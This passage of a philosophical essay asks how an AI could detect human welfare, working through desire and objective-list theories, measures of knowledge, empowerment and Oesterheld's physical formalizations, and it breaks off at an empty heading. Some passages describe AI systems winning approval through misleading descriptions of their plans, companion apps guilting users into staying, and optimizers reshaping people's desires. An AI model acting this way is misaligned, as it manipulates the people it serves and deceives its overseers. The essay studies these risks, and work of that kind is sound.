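One natural reply to the pointers problem is that when the AI's model changes and Ruth's wish no longer has an obvious meaning in the new one, the AI can explain the new model to her and ask her what she wants now. She has an authority over her own preferences that no matching procedure has, and she can settle questions that her past behaviour leaves open.

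Asking Ruth is a much better way to learn what she wants than to learn whether she has it. If the AI asks whether Dana cares about her, Ruth will say yes because she believes it. Her answer is evidence about her beliefs but hardly any evidence about Dana. Ruth can better answer whether it would matter to her if a friend behaved perfectly but felt nothing for her. The AI must then work out whether Dana is like that, and Ruth can't help it find affection in its own model.

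The AI also has to describe its model in words Ruth understands. If the new model represents Dana as a pattern of activity in billions of neurons, someone has to translate the pattern before Ruth can judge it. A translator who writes "Dana is fond of you in the sense of having these dispositions" has already decided part of what Ruth was supposed to judge. Abram Demski, in a sequel also called *The Pointers Problem*, adds that even with a perfect model of human judgement, some options would look good to people without being good. An AI that searches through enough ways to describe its plans will find some that people approve of for the wrong reasons.

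Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people's judgements about their own values change with something as small as the order of the questions. If Dai is right, Ruth may have no settled view for the AI to discover when the questions are strange enough. Her answer would then be a decision she makes on the spot. It may still be better for her to make that decision than for the AI to make it for her, but the AI could influence it by how it words the questions. Infants and animals can't answer at all, so for them the AI has to rely on the other methods.

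### If there are no desires

The AI could also stop using attitudes such as desires in its picture of people. In a 1981 paper, *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that our ordinary explanations of behaviour, in terms of beliefs and desires, make up a theory, and that the theory is probably false. He wrote that it explains little about sleep, mental illness or how people learn, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemists replaced phlogiston, and to find no desires in the brain. If this happened, an AI meant to satisfy desires would lose its target, like Tegmark's AI, whose goal was to get souls into heaven.

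Some critics say the view refutes itself, since Churchland seems to believe that there are no beliefs. He replied that this objection assumes the theory in dispute. He compared it to defending the idea of a vital spirit by arguing that anyone who denied it would have to be dead.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a better answer. Dennett held that a pattern is really present in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing it item by item. He illustrated this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells switch on and off by a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape while they move across the grid. The rule covers only individual cells, but a person who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen with far less work than by calculating every cell, and with only a small risk of error. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires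 are real patterns of this kind in what people do. They would remain even if neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that looked like a single desire.

If Dennett is right, learning more neuroscience won't show that there are no preferences for an AI to satisfy, but it may make them harder to find. An AI with limited computation would probably keep some representation of what people want, because this would let it predict them with little computation. An AI that could simulate everyone's neurons wouldn't need one, so its designers might find no representation of preferences to use in specifying its target. In an earlier essay, Dennett imagined Martians who could predict us by physics alone and argued that they would be missing something real, which an AI meant to satisfy preferences would have to recognize.

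Dennett also accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no deeper fact about which was right. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can therefore still arise. The intentional stance rules out the anti-rational Ruth, because it starts from the normative assumption that agents are roughly rational. This assumption is less useful for identifying smaller errors. One observer may say that a smoker wants to quit but has a weak will, another that he wants to smoke but likes to talk about quitting, and both may predict his behaviour equally well.

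### Actual and idealized preferences

The preferences discussed so far are the ones people actually have, but some of these rest on mistakes. If someone wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, an AI would not benefit her by helping her drink it. Many desire theorists therefore count only idealized preferences. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible.

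Idealization adds a third thing for the AI to recognize, which is what a person would want after learning things she will never learn, so the AI can't check its prediction against her behaviour. It must also separate her errors, which idealization should remove, from her preferences, which it should keep. This is the same separation between planner and reward function that behaviour alone could not provide. An AI that pursues actual preferences needs it too, but can sometimes do without an exact answer by giving people what they ask for.

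If Ruth knew the truth about Dana, she might stop wanting Dana's affection and want never to see her again. But the uninformed Ruth enjoys the visits and might not be better off without them. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory, what matters is what the informed person would want her uninformed self to want. An informed Ruth might well want her uninformed self to keep the friendship, or might want her to be told the truth. The AI would have to predict which, and its answer might depend on the order in which it imagined giving her the information.

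Full information also includes the correct science. An idealized Ruth would know whatever there is to know about neurons, selves and affection, so she would have gone through every ontological crisis that Dai worried about. She would do the rebinding herself, which could solve the problem, but only if there is a fact about how she would do it for the AI to predict. If she has no procedure for such cases, the AI's prediction may depend on arbitrary details of how it imagines her reflecting.

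Holding people's actual preferences fixed also causes problems. niplav argues that a consistent preference implies a further preference that it should persist, so an AI that counts only existing people's preferences will tend to stabilize them. This conflicts with the idea that people should be free to change their values. If the AI also counts the preferences of possible people, and designers of future children could select for a strong wish to have been born, its target would favour creating as many such people as possible, even if they were no happier than anyone else. An optimizer would not limit itself to people, and niplav suspects that whatever most prefers its own existence might look like an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

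## Recognizing the goods on an objective list

The designers of an objective-list target have to define friendship and every other good on the list without relying on what Ruth means by those words. They also have to choose the list, and philosophers have published several.

### Three lists

The legal philosopher John Finnis gave the first list below in his 1980 book *Natural Law and Natural Rights*. He belongs to a school that starts from Thomas Aquinas and holds that practical reason can grasp certain basic goods as self-evidently desirable (Tollefsen, *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*). Fletcher (2013) proposed the second list in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*. Rice (2013) offers the items on the third list as examples in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*.

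| List | Goods | Includes pleasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | No |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | Yes |
| Rice | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure | Yes |

Friendship, or something close to it, appears on all three lists. Pleasure appears on two, and an AI built on either of those has to solve the whole problem of detecting pleasant experience. Finnis's list leaves pleasure out but includes aesthetic experience, which a system that feels nothing presumably can't have, so an AI built on that list would probably still need to tell which systems can feel.

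Most of the other goods depend on minds too. Fletcher points out that a pro-attitude, such as wanting, liking or endorsing something, is a necessary part of every good on his list. Even achievement requires that the person was aiming at what she brought about. Fletcher uses this to answer the objection that a list theorist could call a life good for someone who loathes it. But on this theory, a good can still benefit someone who doesn't want it. If an ascetic who fears for his soul feels pleasure, it is good for him even though he wishes it would stop. Fletcher adds that it doesn't follow that anyone may force the good on him, so the designers would have to give the AI a separate rule against doing so.

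Recognizing most of the goods on Finnis's list requires knowing something about a person's attitudes. The main exception is life, which for Finnis includes health. A surgeon can check that an unconscious patient's liver works without knowing anything about her attitudes.

Even a complete list would leave the AI without a way to compare the goods. Suppose a certain amount of electricity can produce ten units of pleasure or one of friendship, and welfare is the sum. An optimizer would then produce only pleasure, so the list would work like a hedonic target. If a life instead has to contain a minimum of every good to count as good, the AI has to supply them all. Fletcher mentions both kinds of structure and leaves the choice between them open, but a programmer would have to choose.

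### Why a good belongs on the list

The philosopher Roger Crisp separates the question of which things are good for people from the question of what makes them good. Theories that answer the first are enumerative, and theories that answer the second are explanatory. Fletcher illustrates the difference with the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and the divine-command theory, which says that actions are wrong because God forbids them. He argues that hedonism is an enumerative theory with one item on its list, and that the desire theory is explanatory, since it gives a condition for being good and the items on the list depend on what people want.

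The distinction matters when an AI encounters something its designers didn't anticipate. Suppose surgeons learn to connect two people's brains so closely that each has the other's thoughts, and after a while neither can tell whose thought was whose. This might be the closest friendship anyone has had, a new good, or the end of both people's autonomy. An AI with only a list has a few words, such as "friendship" and "autonomy", and no instructions for applying them to this case.

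An explanatory theory supplies a rule for what belongs on the list. According to perfectionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle, things are good for people because they perfect human nature, so knowledge belongs on the list if acquiring it is part of human nature. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing argues that the view is best understood as a higher-level explanation of why certain properties make things good for people at all. On either version, an AI could ask whether joining two brains develops or damages the capacities that make us human.

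To use the rule, the AI has to find human nature in its world model. This may be no easier than finding friendship, because biologists describe a species as a population whose members vary and whose typical features change over time. The joined pair may also no longer have a human nature, in which case a perfectionist has to decide whether they now have a different nature to perfect. An AI that followed the rule rigidly might condemn the operation only because no human has ever lived that way.

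Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, offers an explanation that would be easier to test. He holds that the goods on the list are good because they are desirable, and gives five conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for this:

1. Most people want the thing most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
3. The satisfaction lasts.
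4. People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Health illustrates why Reichlin includes the last two. Healthy people rarely think about their health, but they feel its value when they fall ill. The third condition excludes revenge, and because of it he also doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list.

An AI could investigate most of this with surveys. It could not survey people about joined brains until many had tried them, and even then their satisfaction might be a side effect of the surgery. Treating the five conditions as a definition of what is good is also risky, because an AI that had only those conditions to go by could meet them by changing people until most wanted, enjoyed and missed whatever was cheapest to provide. Reichlin says that people's desires reveal that something is good but do not make it good, and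 he grounds desirability in basic features of human nature.

Defenders of a list that doesn't explain why its items are good say that every theory eventually reaches a claim it can't explain. Fletcher observes that a hedonist can't give an informative answer when asked why pleasure is good. This seems a fair reply to philosophers. To extend the list, he suggests imagining two people with identical goods, adding a candidate good to one life, and asking whether that person is now better off. The judgement gives some evidence, though it can mislead. An AI could use this test for new cases, provided that it leaves the judgement to people.

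### Where knowledge accumulates

Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. A standard counterexample is a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to it, and by luck finds water under a rock. He believed with good reason that there was water there, and he was right, but he didn't know it. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski argued that adding a further condition would not help as long as a false belief could meet every condition except truth, because a belief could then also meet them all and be true only by luck.

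These definitions assume that someone has already found a person and her beliefs. Alex Flint, an independent alignment researcher, made four attempts at a more basic question, the last in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). He asked what it would mean for knowledge to accumulate in one part of a closed physical system, such as a shipping container with animals and computers inside. He wanted to detect when a trained AI had learned more than its makers expected. For example, he would want to switch off a robot vacuum cleaner that had worked out a good deal of human psychology. An AI meant to increase people's knowledge also needs an answer to Flint's question.

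His first idea was to recognize knowledge by its resemblance to the thing it describes. By this test, knowledge accumulates on a ship as its charts come to look more like the coast. But a chart stored as a computer file contains the same knowledge and looks nothing like a coast.

The second idea, mutual information, does not depend on how anyone draws or stores the map. For two things X and Y it is

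I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is the entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out how something is arranged. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and a computer with a camera finds it and records the place. Over many runs, the object's position takes three questions to determine, the record takes three, and the two together also take only three, because one settles the other. The mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. Before the search it was zero.

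However, the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's casing and disturbs its electrons. In time, the casing may carry as much information about the object as the memory does. By this measure, a rock in orbit that is struck by light from the Earth would count as knowing a great deal about human affairs.

Flint therefore tried counting only information held in what he called a digital abstraction layer. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in many ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into two groups, high and low. Anyone who knows which group every cell is in can predict what the computer will do next without knowing anything about individual electrons. The scattered traces in the casing don't form groups of this kind, so they no longer count.

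Measuring knowledge by the mutual information between a system's memory and the detailed state of the whole system gives a high score to a camera that records everything. Its recording contains at least as much information about the surroundings as any model a computer could derive from it, so replacing the recording with a good model can only lower the score, even though people would say the knowledge is in the model. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* found another fault, which Flint accepted. The detailed state of the whole system completely determines the state of the memory, so the mutual information between them is just the entropy of the memory, and a computer that filled its disk with coin tosses would get an excellent score.

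The fourth attempt looked at action. Flint imagines a go-kart that watches the track through a camera and plans each turn in advance. If someone could freeze the world as it enters a right turn and swap in a left turn, it would drive badly, because it had already committed itself to turning right. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do no worse than usual. Flint proposes to measure an agent's knowledge of its surroundings by

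(performance in an environment where it started) − (performance there after a sudden transfer)

over many environments similar to the original one. The simple kart scores zero, and it still scores zero if someone bolts a data recorder to it, which is the right result. But if a ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coast and the ship sinks before anyone uses it, no action ever depended on the chart, so the test finds no knowledge. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the chart was knowledge, and he ends without a definition.

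Some of Flint's readers thought he had given up on mutual information too quickly. One suggested treating mutual information as knowledge in the most basic sense, accepting that the rock has some, and building richer notions on top. Information would be accessible to a thing, relative to a goal, if it made the thing better at reaching that goal. The traces in the rock do not help the rock do anything. Flint liked the simplicity but replied that someone would then have to define a goal. Another commenter said we call the sunken chart knowledge because we expect charts to have readers, so a test for knowledge would have to consider who is around to read it.

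The problem is easier for an AI that promotes welfare, because the knowledge on Finnis's or Rice's list belongs to a person, who is therefore the reader. The AI can ask what Ruth could recall or work out with her own memory in a reasonable time. By this test, the chart at the bottom of the sea benefits nobody. But the navigator who drew it and drowned did know the coast, and a list theorist would say that this was good for him even if he never used the knowledge. The AI would therefore need to consider what he could have done with his knowledge as well as what he did. John Wentworth suggests such a model in a comment on Flint's post. A smith who can't tell two sorts of iron apart has to treat them alike. With a note identifying each sort, he can treat them differently, whether or not he ever does.

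Starting from mutual information also helps with the mirage. Mutual information depends on many possible cases, so one lucky success would hardly change it. Over many deserts, seeing a mirage does little to indicate whether there is water under a rock.

A measure in bits can't distinguish important knowledge from trivia. Rice's list specifies "meaningful knowledge", and *The Elements of Well-Being* specifies "knowledge of important matters". A ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits if all such numbers are equally likely. Whether Dana cares about Ruth is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit. An AI that maximized the information in people's heads would have them memorize the telephone directory. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list because he thinks it benefits someone only when she achieves an aim or exercises an intellectual virtue, and that the benefit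 comes from the achievement or the virtue. This explains why memorizing a directory is worthless to most people, but the AI still has to know whether someone who set out to discover something has discovered it.

### Friendship, deceived friends and AI companions

For two people to be friends in the sense that list theorists have in mind, it seems that at least three things have to be true:

- Each cares about the other.
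- Each cares for the other's own sake, and not only for what the friendship brings.
- They have a history of doing things together and responding to each other.

Aristotle added that each friend must be aware of the other's goodwill. The shared history is easy to recognize, since it consists of events that a camera could record. Ruth and Dana have plenty of it, but Dana doesn't care about Ruth, and her conduct does not reveal this.

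A system that could model Dana in detail might still find out whether she cares about Ruth for Ruth's own sake by asking what Dana would do in situations that never arise. If Dana visits in order to feel decent, she might stop once a pill could give her that feeling, at least once the habit wore off. If she cares about Ruth for Ruth's own sake, the pill would give her no reason to stop. This test resembles the one Kenton and colleagues used to identify agents. The AI would at least know what to look for, but it would need a good model of Dana's motives, which it would have to get by the methods for inferring what anyone wants.

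The AI also has to decide how bad the pretence is. Parfit counts deception among the bads. Rice, in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, argues that false beliefs and unhealthy relationships are bad only when they have bad effects or keep someone from having a good. If he is right, Ruth is better off with Dana than alone, because she enjoys the visits and the pretence deprives her of nothing she would have had alone. On Parfit's list she might be better off alone. An AI looking after many lonely people would act very differently depending on which view its designers chose. On Rice's view, it would have some reason to hire people to pretend to be friends wherever real friends were unavailable.

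Companies now sell something similar in AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and there is decent evidence that people benefit from them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, largely because they felt heard. But in a four-week trial with 981 people, also from 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found that participants who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialize less. Participants chose how much to use it, however, so the loneliness may have come first.

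Both studies measured how people felt and behaved, which matters a great deal to a hedonist, but neither could show whether anyone had gained a friend. Today's companions do rather badly on the three conditions. A company can give a chatbot a stored record of past conversations, which provides a history of a sort. Care is harder to find. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' rankings did not affect their effort, so a model's statement that someone matters to it is weak evidence that it would do anything for her. De Freitas and colleagues also looked at 1,200 goodbyes from users to companion apps. In more than a third, the app tried to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. A friend who did this that often would seem to have an ulterior motive. Here the motive is probably the company's, so it is unclear whose attitudes the AI should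 examine.

Reichlin's conditions would give a different result. One of his five signs of a good is that people miss it deeply. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend. Their grief is evidence that the conversations were worth something to them, but not that the model cared, since people would grieve for Dana as well.

These lists don't require a friend to be human. A future system with lasting memories and a stable concern for one person might meet all three conditions. But an AI that promoted friendship would have a strong reason to also count companions that are easier to produce, because it could supply millions of them with fewer resources than it takes to help two shy neighbours become friends.

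### Autonomy and the measurement of options

Autonomy is on Rice's list, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself. Of the three goods, this is the one for which researchers have come closest to a formula. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe:

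E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here *s* is the agent's present situation, A is what it does over some number of steps, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. The formula measures how much information the agent's actions could carry about the result if it chose them with the probabilities *p(a)* that maximize that information.

If each action has only one possible result, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about. Someone in a locked cell too small to move in can bring about one, which gives 0 bits. Someone at the end of a corridor who can stay or step forward has two, or 1 bit. At a crossroads, where she can stay or take any of four exits, she has five, or about 2.3 bits. If she presses buttons that open doors at random, many results are possible, but her empowerment is zero because her choices don't affect which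 one occurs.

An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without knowing what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) developed this idea, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) applied it to programming assistants. Such assistants often write long stretches of code and guess at decisions the programmer would have liked to make herself. Ellis and colleagues trained one to write only the code that was predictable from what came before, then stop, so that the programmer's next keystrokes would matter more. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31 percent higher rate.

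This is a good result for an assistant, but the study measured whether people liked and used the suggestions, not whether they were living their own lives.

The formula has several gaps as a measure of autonomy. It gives all differences the same weight, so a choice among a thousand breakfast cereals counts as about 10 bits and the choice whether to leave a marriage counts as 1. It also leaves out how a person decides, because it uses whichever probabilities would carry the most information instead of the ones she actually uses. If someone drugged Ruth so that she always took the left-hand door, her empowerment at the crossroads would still be 2.3 bits. Finally, it counts every commitment as a loss. Ruth gives up options when she promises to visit a sick friend on Sundays, so an AI that maximized her options would have a reason to talk her out of it, even though a reflective person may want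 her promises to bind her.

The number also depends on the AI's world model, which determines which outcomes count as different. In a model of individual molecules, a twitch of Ruth's finger produces a vast number of distinguishable results. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this by counting only differences that the agent's own sensors could detect. But this leaves out Ruth's power to affect things she will never observe, such as whether a stranger abroad receives her donation.

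Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham address some of these problems in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They measure a person's power by how well she could achieve a wide range of possible goals, given her limited rationality and social norms. This is closer to autonomy, because options she could never think of or work out how to take contribute little. They then combine everyone's power so that gains for people who have little count for more. Otherwise an AI could raise one person's power by giving her control of her neighbour's front door. They also recommend that the AI pursue this total softly instead of fully maximizing it. Someone still has to choose the range of goals. If it includes "have a friend who cares about me", the AI has to recognize friendship before it can measure power.

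### Whether the words have boundaries that can be learned

Words such as "friendship", "achievement" and "virtue" both describe something and praise it. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words "thick", a term Bernard Williams popularized in 1985, and they disagree about whether the description can be separated from the praise. If it can, an AI could learn which relationships are friendships the way it learns which animals are mammals, without caring about friendship.

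John McDowell argued in 1981 that the things a community groups under a word of admiration may have nothing in common that someone could see without a sense of why the community admires them. Such a person might be unable to predict how its members would apply the word to a new case. For example, someone might need an idea of why kindness matters to see what kind acts have in common.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn these words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. That agreement would be a miracle unless people had picked up some pattern. If so, a good enough learner could presumably find it too. Williams had taken a position between these. He thought that an observer, like an anthropologist in a foreign culture, has to grasp the point of the word but does not have to share the values behind it.

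Williams's view seems the most plausible one for AI. Language models can already explain why Dana isn't much of a friend, and they don't need to want friends of their own to do so. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument applies only where people agree, and people disagree about whether a chatbot that remembered everything about someone and never tired of her could be her friend. When they argue about such a case, they are partly deciding what they want to honour and protect as friendship, so an AI that predicted their usage perfectly would predict that they disagree.

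An AI that only answered questions could report the argument without settling it, but one that aims at friendship has to act. It will favour whichever arrangement is easiest to produce and still fits the word "friendship". People learned that word from schoolmates and neighbours, and they have probably never had to judge an arrangement like this one.

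## The three targets written in one physical model

Researchers have mostly studied experience, preferences and objective goods separately, so it is hard to tell how much a detector for one relies on a detector for another. Caspar Oesterheld made a comparison possible by writing a preference target, and later a kind of hedonic target, as sums over the same physical world.

### A world that contains only cells

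Economists and game theorists already had formulas for adding up people's welfare, but these start from a list of agents and a utility function for each one. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) objected that the physical world doesn't come with either. Brains obey the same laws as everything else, so an AI can't use these formulas to work out which objects matter or what they want.

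He therefore chose a very simple kind of world, a cellular automaton like the Game of Life, which Dennett used. Each cell has one of a few states, and a rule turns the state of the whole world at one time step into its state at the next. A history, *h*, is the full sequence of states. A structure is any finite set of cells with their states at a particular step. If our world were an automaton, Ruth's brain would be a structure, but so would half a chair, or a thousand cells scattered across the galaxy. The description does not specify which structures are agents.

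Oesterheld represents preferences as utility functions, *u*, that assign a number to a whole history, so he can add up the welfare of different individuals. He grants that this doesn't solve the problem of comparing welfare between individuals. The functions *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, but someone with 2*u* counts twice as much in a sum.

### Inferring a structure's goal

To find out what a very odd organism wants, one could put it in different environments and see what it tends to bring about. This needs two corrections. Entropy rises almost everywhere, so an organism that raises entropy hasn't shown that it wants to. And some goals are too intricate to be plausible explanations of anything. Oesterheld uses Bayes' theorem to make both corrections:

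P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

The left side is the probability that *u* is the structure's goal. Since a collection of cells has no hidden label that states its goal, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose the structure, and placed it in the world at that time step, in order to maximize *u*. The terms on the right then have these meanings:

- P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximize *u* would choose this structure.
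- P(u) is the plausibility of *u* as a goal before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours utility functions that a short computer program can specify. He doesn't intend it to exclude evil or banal goals.
- P(structure) is the probability of the structure whatever the goal. It equals the sum of P(structure | u) × P(u) over all utility functions, so dividing by it makes the probabilities of the rival goals add up to 1.

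Suppose a million structures, including a thermostat, would raise entropy about equally well, but only ten of them, again including the thermostat, would keep a room at 20 degrees. A chooser who wanted to raise entropy would have a one in a million chance of picking the thermostat, compared with one in ten for a chooser who wanted a steady temperature. If the two goals were equally plausible to begin with, then once the thermostat is picked, the steady temperature is 100,000 times as probable as entropy.

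The method reverses Dennett's intentional stance. Like that stance, it assumes that agents are roughly rational, so it also excludes the anti-rational Ruth. It has no separate term for a person's errors, so a mistake they make regularly will look like something they want.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. In one combination that is always available, the system "believes" that any departure from its actual behaviour will leave it no chance of success. They doubt that this reading would ever be a useful explanation of a real agent, but their framework has no way to rank it below a better one. In Oesterheld's formula, only the prior over goals, P(u), can rank it lower.

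### Adding up every structure

A structure's welfare is the score of the actual history under every possible utility function, weighted by the probability that the function is the structure's own:

U(structure) = sum over *u* of P(u | structure) × u(h)

Oesterheld says this weighted sum is all there is to the structure's welfare. Although it looks like an estimate of some unknown true welfare, Oesterheld denies that any such welfare exists, because only the structure does.

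He adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step to get the total that an AI should maximize. He includes every structure because a narrower rule would need a sharp physical definition of life, personhood or consciousness. He expects structures without a purpose to have almost no effect on which history is favoured, because nearly all of their probability should go to constant utility functions, which score every history the same.

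This holds only if the AI cannot turn agents into non-agents. Suppose a random pattern of cells gets a constant score of 0.5 and Ruth's welfare is 0.3. Replacing Ruth with the random pattern would raise the total. The constant therefore determines how good a life has to be before it is better than no life. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes a related oddity, which he credits to Lukas Gloor. If satisfied preferences are good in themselves, one could improve the world by giving everybody the preference that 2 + 2 = 4.

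Oesterheld admits that nobody can compute the formula, even for a small automaton, because it adds up infinitely many terms and the prior he suggests is incomputable. He also says that applying it to our world would require complete information about every particle and a translation into actual physics. In an infinite world, the total may be infinite or depend on the order of the terms, although he thinks one could often still compare two histories by adding up the differences between them.

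Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total, which is hard to check because nobody can compute his formula. Tomasik has a similar worry about microscopic processes that behave a little like thermostats. He gives a thermostat some moral weight, but so little that he would rather thwart ten million of them than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds, and he suggests that a system's complexity adds to its weight. Oesterheld's formula has no weighting for complexity, and a rough calculation suggests that it needs one. Suppose a patch of 100 cells is all off. A chooser with no goal would be equally likely to pick any of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so the probability of this one is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A chooser who wanted the cells to be off would pick it almost certainly. Even if that goal takes 40 more bits to specify, which makes it 2⁴⁰ times less plausible initially,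 it ends up 2⁶⁰ times as probable as having no goal. The formula would therefore count empty space as having a satisfied preference for being empty.

The last limit is that P(structure | u) depends on what a rational chooser would do, and philosophers disagree about that. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since nothing the player does now can change their contents. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so usually end up rich. A structure that takes only the closed box therefore looks well suited to making money under evidential decision theory and badly suited to it under causal decision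 theory.

### Happiness as believing that one has what one wants

In a 2018 preprint, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld changed one term. He replaced the actual score u(h) with the score one would expect from looking at the structure alone:

H(structure) = sum over *u* of P(u | structure) × E[u(h) | structure]

The new term averages the score over all histories that could contain this structure, weighted by probability, so the formula also needs a prior over histories. The reasoning is that a brain usually gets into a given state by learning something. If brains in that state mostly occur in histories where some claim is true, Oesterheld treats the brain as believing it, even when the claim is false.

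His example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read about it, studied the statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her memories carry traces of all this. If someone reading those memories would conclude that the environment is in a bad state, the formula scores Anna as unhappy.

The theory behind the formula is older. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, argues that the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same, because pleasure consists in wanting something for its own sake while believing that one has it. He reaches this view partly through the problem of remote desires. Someone might hope that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, but it would be absurd to say that she is better off if it is. Parfit's solution was to count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood instead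 counts a desire only if the person thinks it is satisfied, and makes the benefit equal to the intensity of the desire. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a view between the two, on which a satisfied desire benefits someone only if she is aware that she has the desire and that it is satisfied. An AI following this view would have to check both the world and the person's awareness of it.

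### What a brain encodes and what its owner believes

The most serious of Oesterheld's several objections to his own formula is that a brain can encode information its owner doesn't believe. The expected score uses everything an ideal reasoner could infer from every cell of the structure. Suppose Ruth wants to be healthy, feels well, and has a tumour that nobody has found. If the structure is her whole body, an ideal reasoner could infer from its state that she is almost certainly ill, so the formula treats her as believing she is ill. Flint's measure of knowledge by mutual information had the same fault.

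The expected score also depends on what usually accompanies a brain like Ruth's. If an AI gave most lonely people false friends, brains like hers would mostly occur in histories where the friend doesn't care. Her score would fall, although she would feel as sure of Dana as before. The formula would then discourage mass deception, which is welcome, but it would do so only because it no longer tracks how happy she is.

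A detector can read information out of a system even when that information does not govern what the system does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model called gpt-oss-20b, which had to find its way through a 9-by-9 grid, drawn in text, and fetch a key to get through a locked door. A detector that read the model's internal activations could tell with 100 percent accuracy whether the model had the key before it started reasoning, even in situations the detector had not trained on. But in three failures that the researchers examined closely, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked. Editing the activations during reasoning gave the researchers only limited control over the model's moves. These results come from one model in one small grid.

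*Are language models rational?* (2024) draws the same distinction in philosophical terms. On its account, a system that carries information believes it only if it also has an internal state of believing it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a belief-like representation must meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Oesterheld's expected score is coherent because it obeys the laws of probability, but it doesn't test whether the person uses the information.

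To fix this, he proposes ignoring most of the physical detail and considering only the algorithm the brain runs. That requires telling which algorithm a physical object runs, which he says is difficult. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* offers a formal procedure for deciding which computations the physical universe carries out, even when different hypotheses describe physical states in different terms. An AI could use such a procedure to find Ruth's algorithm, but it would still have to work out which part of the algorithm is a belief about Dana.

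People also draw the wrong conclusions from what they know. Oesterheld imagines Bob, who knows the accident statistics for his region. Given how much he drives, those statistics imply a 0.01 percent chance that he will die in a crash next year. But Bob thinks he is a better driver than most and puts his risk at 0.0001 percent, so the formula underestimates his happiness. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, but lottery winners are usually delighted for a while and then get used to it. Counting only recent changes in belief would fix this, but the AI would need to know which earlier structure was the same person. Oesterheld also considers giving more weight to whatever the person is thinking about at the time.

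### A list of goods in the same notation

Neither of Oesterheld's papers covers objective lists. The formula below is only an illustration, with no published proposal behind it:

L(structure) = sum over goods *k* of *w*ₖ × Dₖ(structure, h)

Dₖ is a detector whose output, from 0 to 1, measures how fully the structure has good *k* in history *h*, and *w*ₖ is the weight the designers give that good. The weights are the same for everybody, but P(u | structure) differs from person to person.

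The formula is short because all the difficulty is in the detectors. A friendship detector would have to locate Dana in the history and examine her attitudes. In Oesterheld's terms, it might estimate the probability that Dana's own utility function gives a higher score to histories in which Ruth does well. A knowledge detector would have to identify what Ruth believes and check whether it is true.

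### The deceived friend in numbers

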